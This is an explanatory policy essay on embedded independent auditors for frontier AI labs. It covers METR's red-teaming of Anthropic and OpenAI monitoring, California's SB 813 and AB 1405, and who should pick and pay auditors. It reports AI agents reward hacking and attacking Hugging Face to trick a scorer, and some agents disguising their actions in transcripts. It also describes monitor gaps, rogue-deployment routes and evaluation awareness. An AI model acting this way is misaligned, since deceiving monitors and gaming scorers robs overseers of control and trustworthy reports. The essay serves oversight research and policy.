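Some people who fear advanced AI worry that an audit will make dangerous research look respectable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, and called for an international halt. They were not writing about California's plan, but if they are right, an auditor could truthfully report that a laboratory had followed every rule, and the laboratory's work could still lead to a catastrophe.

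Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in 2022 of a related problem, "audit washing," in which a weak or poorly defined audit gives a company credit it has not earned. A laboratory could use a favorable report to reassure investors and to tell lawmakers they need not consider a pause. SB 813's disclaimer would not prevent this, because a company could still advertise the auditor's endorsement without claiming the state's.

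This is a serious risk, but some organizations that want the most dangerous research stopped still support audits. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute organized a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. A year later, the institute signed the ARI letter in favor of mandatory audits.

Slowing research also requires someone to check that it has slowed. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, the "speed limits" bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker, includes such checks. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories could devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter, and independent checkers would verify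 the companies' monthly safety reports.

An engineer could evade such a limit by labeling a job as routine software testing when a model was using it to design its successor. An auditor inside the company could challenge that label. A complete ban would need the same check, since a company could continue forbidden research under another name.

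## What auditors can see from inside a company

An auditor must see a research job to challenge its label. Supporters of embedded auditors argue that such access reveals risks that remote testing misses. By December 2026 there was some evidence on this, because METR had published results from four assessments inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Two were the small pilots that GovAI discussed in its September paper, and the other two appeared in October and November.

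Remote testing was already becoming less informative. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR needed harder tasks or better information, and Anthropic supplied a little better information. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, its main evidence had become information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of remote access.

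This was a sensible way to judge a model too capable for the tests to measure, but METR had few ways to check what Anthropic told it. Claims about the company's own practices are even harder to check from outside. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of that report. Reviewers with only a report to read can spot a weak argument or a missing experiment, but they cannot check the logs to see whether a factual claim is true.

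A company could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test. GovAI doubts this would work well, because outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original. Developers also change their models, tools and permissions so often that the copy would soon be out of date.

### Systems, staff and documents

An auditor with access to systems can use the company's live monitoring software, its code and its sandboxes, which are closed environments that AI agents are not supposed to leave. For example, if the company claims that its monitors detect when an agent copies confidential files, the auditor can test this by having an agent copy a dummy file and timing how long a person takes to see the alert.

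Staff can explain what nobody has written down, such as which alerts everyone ignores. GovAI suggests that auditors interview them, watch demonstrations, attend relevant meetings and read internal messaging channels. In METR's earlier study of four companies, for example, an Anthropic employee said that the company's main defense against reward hacking had been to make training tasks harder to cheat on. (Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.)

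Useful documents include incident logs, board minutes, unredacted safety reports, and transcripts of an agent's actions and, often, its written reasoning. These records show how safeguards performed over months, which a live test lasting one afternoon cannot show.

Staff accounts, documents, logs and tests can each expose mistakes in the others. An engineer may believe that a monitor covers every agent, but a test can show that it doesn't. A log can show that a team took four days to respond to an alert that its manager remembers handling immediately. Staff can explain why a log has a gap or why a set of documents is less complete than it looks.

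METR and Redwood Research ran into the last of these problems at OpenAI. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later said it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. A search like that can miss agents that helped plan an attack but did not carry it out. The investigators reported the limitation, and OpenAI gave them a broader set. The investigators also initially mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

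Even with this access, employees may censor themselves around an auditor or move sensitive discussions to a channel the auditor cannot read. Lawyers may resist handing over documents that a court could later demand, and testing a live monitor can set off false alarms during real work. GovAI therefore expects most assessments to need all three sources.

How much of each source an auditor sees depends on the terms of access. GovAI's standard is access parity, under which auditors see what the developer's own staff see when doing similar risk assessments or senior alignment research. This is practical because nobody has to list every relevant file in advance.

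But parity also gives the auditor the same blind spots as the risk team. A company could hide a research project from both without breaking the rule. Parity can also fall short when everyone acts in good faith. The investigators at OpenAI could not question the main model in the Hugging Face attack, though that would have been an obvious experiment. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

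GovAI accepts that an evaluator could in theory work remotely with the same access as a remote employee, and logs contain the same information wherever they are read. On-site work has security advantages and lets an auditor ask an engineer a follow-up question within minutes. Nobody has compared an on-site team with a remote team that had equal access. Most of the benefit of embedding auditors probably comes from their access, and a smaller, less certain part comes from being in the building.

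### Where GovAI would look first

GovAI would have auditors start with how a company manages its internal AI agents, which often have more freedom than the products it sells. These agents may write the company's code, run its experiments or help train its next model.

Auditors would check how much of the AI agents' activity the monitors cover, how reliably the monitors detect harm, and what happens after an alert. Running the best monitor on everything is expensive, so companies tend to use cheap monitors widely and save stronger ones for work that seems riskier. A dangerous task wrongly classed as low-risk may therefore get only a weak monitor.

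A monitor is often another AI model that reads what an agent does. METR found in separate research that letting the monitor also read the agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52 to 80 percent. The gain could disappear if models reason without readable text or learn to control what they write, and GovAI notes that OpenAI's Astra model is better at both than its predecessor. An auditor would therefore have to repeat these measurements for new models.

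An alert also has to reach a person in time to prevent damage. Later filters may discard it, or someone may read it hours too late. Anthropic has acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the summarizing and human-review stages of its monitoring. An outside tester could hardly examine those stages, since they consist largely of queues, staffing and work habits.

**Limits on what agents can reach.** If monitoring fails, a sandbox may still contain an agent, and an agent without the right password cannot open the company's most sensitive files. Auditors would test whether these barriers hold and whether each agent has only the tools, data and computing power its task requires. Spare computing power is especially worrying because an agent could use it to keep running unnoticed.

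Anthropic has reported that it sandboxes only some of its internal agents, while OpenAI requires isolation for work that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model. An auditor could ask what the unsandboxed agents do and whether the company has a good reason not to sandbox them. GovAI knew of no full trial of this kind of assessment. Companies may resist one because a description of a sandbox's weak points would help an attacker.

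**Alignment during training.** Outside testers usually examine a finished model, but some warning signs may be visible only earlier. A model can begin to pursue a hidden goal during training, then learn to describe its reasoning in harmless terms. Auditors who test checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, could see the behavior appear and then become hidden. The rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of training.

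Auditors could also look for faults in training. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let a model's private reasoning affect its rewards in 8 percent of training episodes. This can teach a model to write reasoning that earns rewards, whether or not that reasoning is honest. Anthropic's automated tests also found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An outsider who runs the same tests on the finished model may miss such a problem too.

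This is probably the hardest of the three areas to audit. Auditors need to be about as skilled as the company's senior alignment researchers, and they need access to training methods that competitors would want to see. A less demanding approach would be for auditors to write tests that the developer runs on its own checkpoints. This could only be a first step, because the auditors would depend on the developer to run the tests properly and report every result.

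### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR (2026) describes the first pilot, in which David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. The pilot ended by late March. Some of the flaws he found would have let agents' work escape monitoring, and the company fixed one of them within 24 hours. Rein could also fool the monitors with very basic methods. He suspected that between 5 and 20 basic flaws remained that agents could find and exploit.

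He still thought the monitoring was useful. If Anthropic's models had been highly misaligned, he expected it to catch at least some of their attacks, probably within days or weeks. The chance of catching any particular attack was much lower, and some of the missed attacks could have enabled worse ones.

The most serious finding was that Anthropic's agents could sometimes have started a rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, if they knew certain facts about the monitoring that models usually could not guess. Staff could easily have shut such a deployment down, and the models seemed too unskilled to carry one out without a fatal mistake. Rein asked them to sort 32 ideas for evading Anthropic's controls into good and bad ones. The best model got 59 percent right, when guessing would give about 50. A human researcher got around 90 percent on a sample of 12.

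METR concluded that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk. That was reassuring in March, but Rein wrote that much of his confidence relied on "security by obscurity." The flaws were tolerable because the models didn't know about them and were bad at exploiting them. That protection could disappear if models became more capable or were trained on the relevant code, even if the monitoring stayed the same.

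Rein's result is good evidence for inside access because the risk depended on both the flaws and the models' ability to use them. A remote evaluator could have shown that the models were poor at planning attacks, but without access to Anthropic's systems would not have known how much the company was relying on that weakness.

METR calls the access substantial and mentions no refused requests. The main limits were one person's time and a narrow scope. Rein examined only a subset of the monitoring, and GovAI points out that the published findings do not mention testing whether alerts reached the right people. His colleagues were also poorly placed to check his work, because only some METR staff saw a redacted version of the 26-page report that Anthropic received in full.

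METR later used the findings in its broader study of the four companies, which it described in May. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. METR could have assessed the means and perhaps the motive by testing the models alone, but it needed to know about the companies' safeguards to judge the opportunity.

### Six days at OpenAI

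In the second pilot, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated a past incident. They arrived at OpenAI on July 29 for a planned two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what OpenAI's agents did before and during the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test.

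The investigators also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers, as the usual explanation of the attack holds. Locking up the answers would therefore not have removed the motive. The investigators could tell this because OpenAI let them read the agents' raw reasoning. Logs of the intrusion at Hugging Face would have recorded what the agents took, but probably not why.

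The team examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. To estimate how much was missing, they randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to find the action that had produced each one in the transcripts. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 percent of the relevant activity. The gaps arose partly because some agents' environments had reset and wiped recent records.

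Some of the surviving records were false, because agents had disguised some of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor of AI agents therefore has to consider that the agents may have altered the records, just as a financial auditor has to consider that managers may have altered the books.

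Three people could not read all this in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. The work used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. The team expected that others remained. The analysis also relied, a little awkwardly, on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, though the team checked what it could by hand.

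Even the pace of the investigation depended on OpenAI. By the last visit, the company had raised the limit on how much text the team could process each minute tenfold. It had also removed filters that had blocked some of the analysis because of its hacking content. The investigation would have been much weaker without these generous decisions.

OpenAI was less accommodating about scope. The team could request data but not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI chose the period investigated, June 26 to July 13. The agreed terms excluded the earlier episodes in training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They also excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, and whether OpenAI's investigation and repairs were adequate.

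The report therefore explains the agents' behavior much better than the company's. It could not address why OpenAI's leaders failed to grasp the problem in early July and let testing resume, because the investigation did not include interviews with managers or access to their messages. That question bears directly on whether an auditor could have prevented the attack.

### The monitors at OpenAI

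A second METR team was already at OpenAI when the investigators arrived. From July 21 to August 11, Rein and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research tested the system that monitors the company's internal agents for misconduct. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they could see the company's code, its internal documents and the monitors' instructions. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI.

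One of the red team's main tasks was to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI's system could monitor. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2 percent of activity was eligible for monitoring in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only about 75 to 94 percent, with substantial uncertainty, in a broader category of internal agents running on OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI had earlier reported that less than 0.1 percent of traffic escaped monitoring. These figures may cover different kinds of work, and an outsider who sees only the best one could easily think the whole company was well monitored.

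Rein and Kaufman also found several previously unknown weaknesses. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reported that agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. The pair were looking for what agents could do in principle, so this does not mean that any agent had done it.

OpenAI has since told METR that it patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) pointed out that the findings describe the system through July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so they do not establish how much it covers now. METR published its summary on October 22, three months later, and the system had changed in the meantime. A team that had stayed at OpenAI could have tested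 the repairs as the company made them.

### Eleven weeks on a harder question

The longest assessment so far began at Anthropic on August 12, a month before Dario Amodei publicly promised to host evaluators. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who worked until October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

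METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought it could plausibly have been closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80 percent.

The team had good reason to give such a wide range, even with so much access. Anthropic's own index of model ability suggested a factor of 1.9, but METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors did. Much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication also had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it.

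Anthropic has said it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. This assessment seems to have narrowed that gap considerably. But auditors can't learn from a company what it doesn't know itself, and companies are still working out what to measure for recursive self-improvement, where AVERI wants auditors to start.

Inside access still changed what outsiders could learn. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor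 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement was defensible, but the difference between "not yet 2" and "about 2" may affect whether a company has reached its own warning level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had much less basis for saying so.

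### One visit or a permanent desk

METR has worked inside the two companies for periods of six days to eleven weeks. GovAI sets out the advantages and drawbacks of several schedules that a law could require.

| When auditors come | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Once, by agreement | Easy to arrange, and good for trying a new method | The company can choose a flattering moment |
| At regular intervals | Auditors can compare results and check earlier repairs | The company can prepare, and problems can develop between visits |
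| After an incident or major change | Scarce auditors go where the risk has changed | The company usually has to tell them that something has happened |
| Without warning | Auditors are more likely to see ordinary conditions | Vetting and equipment are hard to arrange at short notice |
| Continuously | Auditors can follow changes and repairs as they occur | It takes the most staff, and auditors may grow close to employees |

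Anthropic's experience in the spring shows how little a single visit may cover. Rein had finished by late March, and the first of the company's hacking-test incidents went unnoticed in April. Rein was not there to examine those tests, so he did not overlook the incident. But a company that cited his visit as proof of good oversight would have misled the public.

Another problem with fixed periods is that auditors don't know how much work there is until they start. If OpenAI had held the investigators to two days, their report would have relied on the 285 transcripts from the first search. GovAI suggests letting periodic reviews run until the auditors have completed an agreed set of tests or reached an agreed level of confidence, up to a maximum length.

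Reviews that follow an incident can be thorough, but they can't start until someone recognizes the incident. OpenAI staff saw some of the troubling behavior in May but didn't treat it as an emergency, so a rule that called in auditors after a serious incident might not have brought them in until July. GovAI's proposed triggers also include changes to a model's tools, permissions or monitoring. Such changes are easier to define than serious incidents, but they may happen every week at a busy laboratory.

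Surprise inspections work well when evidence can be cleaned up quickly, as in a restaurant kitchen. They add less when the evidence is hard to alter, such as six months of system logs, and they could be disruptive if a company had to pause a large training run. A resident auditor who already has a company laptop can get much of the benefit with little disruption by picking an alert at random, without notice, and asking to see what happened to it.

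GovAI would accept regular reviews, with extra visits after major changes, only where companies cannot yet manage continuous assessment. The pilots support this preference for continuous assessment fairly well. Anthropic repaired one flaw in a day, and OpenAI was rebuilding its monitoring while Rein and Kaufman tested it. When systems change that quickly, a quarterly review would describe an earlier version.

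The main argument against continuous assessment is that it ties up people who could be testing models elsewhere. It would be wasteful at a company whose systems changed slowly, though GovAI expects this to be uncommon. To keep resident auditors independent, GovAI suggests that colleagues based outside the company periodically review their findings. For the review to work, those colleagues would need to see more than a redacted report.

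### Degrees of assurance

Independent audits can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper from AVERI by Miles Brundage, who leads the organization, and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels to label the difference. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

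The levels would help readers compare reports. If a two-week review and a year of continuous checking had different levels, a company could not reasonably present them as equal. A legislature could also require a minimum level without specifying every file an auditor must see.

METR has not graded its assessments on this scale, but none comes close to the top. All were limited in time or scope, and all relied on the company's cooperation. At OpenAI, for example, the investigators noticed no sign that anyone had edited the transcripts, but they relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. Access parity alone would not solve this, because employees usually trust the company's records too. To reach the highest level, auditors would need evidence the company could not alter, such as logs that an outside system recorded at the time.

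The two small pilots are strongest as evidence that companies have flaws their own staff have missed. One person found several at Anthropic in three weeks, and there were probably others he didn't find. The pilots also show that companies can give outsiders access to sensitive systems and get useful work from them. The later assessments at both companies also suggest this.

These assessments cannot show how often an auditor would miss something. Measuring that would require a trial in which someone planted known flaws and counted how many the auditors found. They also do not show what would happen at a company that did not want the auditors there. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to every assessment, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when it could have let them leave with an incomplete report. A reluctant company could have held the investigators to the original two-day agreement.

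## Who would license, choose and pay the auditors

METR could work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies wanted it there. California's November recommendations would make such visits compulsory but would let the legislature decide who picks the auditors and who pays them. These decisions matter nearly as much as access, because an auditor who can open every file may still soften a finding to keep the contract.

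According to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), some evaluators have told Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in." She did not name them or give examples of what they had left out, so it is hard to tell how common such caution is.

### The two laws signed in September

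Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Unlike the Illinois law, neither requires companies to hire an auditor, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) called them "new audit requirements." SB 813 lets expert auditors apply for a state designation. AB 1405 will make auditors register with the state before they sell certain kinds of audit.

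| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The Government Operations Agency writes the criteria for designating auditors | The law sets rules of conduct, and the agency may add to them |
| Who qualifies | Auditors whom the agency judges to be expert in assessing AI risks | Any auditor who files the required information and pays a yearly fee |
| Conflicts of interest | The agency must consider whether the auditor is free of the company's control; fees may not depend on the result | No interest likely to impair independence, no auditing one's own work, no job talks with the company during the audit |
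| Sanctions | Suspension or loss of the designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcer |
| Start dates | In force January 1, 2027; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Registry due by January 1, 2029, when registration becomes compulsory for auditors |
| Must a company hire an auditor? | No | No |

SB 813 lost much of its substance late in the legislative process. Under the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed on July 1, a new commission would have written two kinds of safety standard for AI systems, one for meeting state law and a stricter one for going well beyond it. The committee described independent verification organizations as "super-auditors" that could judge a system against the stricter standard.

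The legislature dropped the commission and both standards before it passed the bill. SB 813 as enacted has the Government Operations Agency decide which auditors are good enough, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how safe an AI system should be. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts to help identify standards, and it must report the findings to the legislature. This work could lead to the minimum standards that the November recommendations call for, but the law doesn't require it to.

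Under the new timetable, the agency's criteria are due on the day the Assure Act would ordinarily take effect if it passed in 2027, so laboratories might have to admit auditors before the state had processed any applications. The criteria might also suit the job poorly, because SB 813 directs the agency to consider an applicant's ability to assess AI systems "in operation," and the worst incidents of 2026 involved prototypes under test. The agency may add its own criteria, so it could fix this mismatch without new legislation.

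The Business Software Alliance (BSA) also argued that the bill did too little to ensure that auditors would be competent and credible, and feared that people would come to expect a state-designated auditor where another kind of accountability would work better. The final text requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, but lets the agency decide how many are enough. The agency must also be ready to suspend auditors for poor cybersecurity, which partly addresses companies' fears about where their secrets would end up.

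The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework." AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors but sets few entry requirements. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires an auditor to submit its contact details, any certifications, a list of the California laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. The law requires no examination, and although each audit team must have the necessary skills, the agency can investigate only after it receives a complaint. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy most of the law's requirements, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates them if they violate AB 1405.

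The legislature also weakened the rules on changing jobs. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as they finish. The law is slightly stricter about moves in the other direction. A company's former employee may not audit work that they were materially responsible for, or materially participated in, during the previous 12 months.

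It is unclear how much of AB 1405 would apply to embedded auditors. The bill covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor checking whether a laboratory met a state rule on monitoring hacking tests would probably need to register, but a team estimating how much AI was speeding up the laboratory's research, as METR did at Anthropic, probably would not. AB 1405 also does not affect audits required by any other law that takes effect first, and a company or an auditor might argue that the Assure Act is such a law. The legislature could avoid that argument by writing rules on independence into the Assure Act.

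### Who picks and who pays

Both laws let a company choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 expressly allows fees at market rates, and AB 1405 provides that reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a conflict of interest. Companies' financial audits work the same way, and their history gives some cause for concern. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work.

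Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which let listed companies keep paying their auditors but banned those auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for them. The act also moved the hiring decision from managers to a committee of independent directors and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors' work. California's two laws don't specify who inside an AI company hires the auditor, and they don't provide for routine inspection of audits.

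A company that chooses its own auditors can start quickly, find people with the right expertise and vet them before they see its most valuable files. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. A state official might not have chosen as well. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of all four choices, though he thought the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.

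A ban on fees that depend on the result prevents a company from paying more for a favorable one. But the company can still hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor that wants another contract has a reason to please it. A long contract that the company could not cancel would help, as would a rule requiring the company to explain to the state why it replaced an auditor.

METR avoids part of the problem by relying on donations and taking no money from frontier developers. But it still depends on developers such as Anthropic for access, and if Bauer-Kahan's evaluators are typical, the hope of being invited back may influence an evaluator as much as a fee would. Donations are also an uncertain way to pay for audits required by law, because the requirement would remain even if donors stopped giving.

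The state could instead assign the auditor and charge the company for the audit. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal version. A clearinghouse under government oversight would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and match them with companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system, including new auditing firms. Garcia and Siegel Singh would keep private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. They want Congress to give agencies a role in supervising private auditors while it still can.

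The opt-in fee is this plan's weakness, because the companies that most need a neutral auditor may be the least likely to opt in. California could copy the plan's neutral assignment of auditors but make the fee compulsory.

Congress once came close to a similar system for credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest rating turned out to be nearly worthless. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign the agencies instead. The final law ordered a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system. Issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies, which suggests that assignment may be hard to introduce once an industry is used to choosing.

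Having an official assign auditors also has drawbacks. An official who did not understand the work might send a cybersecurity firm to judge a model's alignment. A company might also have good grounds to refuse a particular auditor, perhaps because a competitor employs the auditor's brother. The law could let the company submit a written objection, with reasons, to someone other than the official who made the assignment, with a time limit to keep companies from using objections to delay the audit.

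The third model is a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, because donations are too small and unpredictable to support the work. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, would convene its founding members and supply the first money. An auditor paid from the fund would not depend on any single company's fee. But if the members could decide each year how much to contribute, they could together cut the fund's money after audits they disliked. A compulsory levy would prevent this. The board that inspects financial auditors raises most of its money through a levy on listed companies, based on their market value.

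If six audit teams each cost $10 million a year, a fund financed by a levy would need $60 million a year, and the largest companies could easily pay their share. Deciding who would run the fund is harder. It would do little for auditors' independence if each company could still use the money to hire the auditor of its choice.

### What happened when Gujarat changed the system

A change in who assigns and pays auditors has been tested, though in an industry very different from AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Before the experiment, the factories chose and paid these auditors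 themselves.

The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign 233 of 473 factories to a new system, leaving the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they randomly matched auditors with factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories soon afterward. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

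Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common kind of air pollution. The engineers' repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that some may have been made up.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

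This is the best evidence available, and it should make a legislature wary of letting AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, or auditors' knowledge that an engineer might repeat the test. If the repeat tests caused most of the improvement, California could leave payment arrangements unchanged and spend its money on checking the auditors.

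The comparison with AI is also loose. An engineer can measure the dust in a factory's smoke, and a second engineer can check the result the following week. Nobody can measure a model's alignment like that. Some facts about an AI laboratory are closer to a smokestack reading, such as the share of its agents' work that a monitoring system covers. OpenAI's figure for that share differed from METR's, and a second team with the same logs could have told the state whether the two figures measured the same thing.

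Gujarat's auditors were giving the regulator false numbers, but no one has shown that AI evaluators do this. An AI evaluator who hopes to be invited back is more likely to avoid an awkward subject. Repeating the measurements would not reveal the omission, because the first report would contain nothing false. To catch it, a second team would need to choose some of its own questions.

Random assignment also works better when many auditors can do roughly the same job. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and enough auditing firms to cover them. California would have a handful of frontier developers and, for some kinds of work, perhaps three or four suitable teams. If the state excluded teams with conflicts of interest, it might have only one left to assign.

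### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators have tried to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside testing groups that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. On September 18, 2026, six days after Dario Amodei promised to host evaluators, the Forum published an open letter on what it thought such arrangements needed. The letter had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200.

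AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar frontier AI companies from owning or governing the organizations that evaluate them. Companies and evaluators should have no other significant business between them, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings. Evaluators should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control. The letter also calls on each company to admit several evaluation organizations with different expertise and to encourage them to explain where they disagree.

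The Forum's condition on other business is stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, one of the evaluators Anthropic named in October, takes in around $70 billion a year, so it easily passes the test of dependence. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to large businesses, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. That looks like significant business, so Accenture would probably fail the Forum's test.

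The Forum's rule seems better. Accenture could do without Anthropic as a partner, but the executives who run the partnership would not want to lose it, and they might pressure colleagues who were about to publish something embarrassing to Anthropic. Accenture could reduce this risk by keeping the two teams apart, but Arthur Andersen's experience with Enron is a reason to prefer a firm that has no other business with the developer it audits.

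Evaluators that sell software face a similar problem. If a laboratory installed Watcher, Apollo Research's monitoring product, AB 1405 would bar Apollo from auditing that part of the laboratory's monitoring, because auditors may not judge systems they materially designed. Apollo could still examine the laboratory's training methods, unless the sale were large enough to compromise its overall independence.

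Ownership is also complicated. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. A small stake is not the same as owning or governing a company, so the arrangement probably satisfies the Forum's letter. But it gives one of OpenAI's main competitors an interest in a firm that will see some of OpenAI's private work. Any bias would make the auditor harsher, and OpenAI presumably knew of the investment when it chose Goodfire.

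Joe Bak-Coleman, a scientist who studies collective behavior, finds larger gaps in AEF-1, an earlier and longer Forum standard published in December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also considers AEF-1 too lenient on family ties, and it allows evaluators' donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of them but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling them.

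Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating her company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, plus shares to replace the ones he gave up. He also worries that he won't be invited back if his report is harsh.

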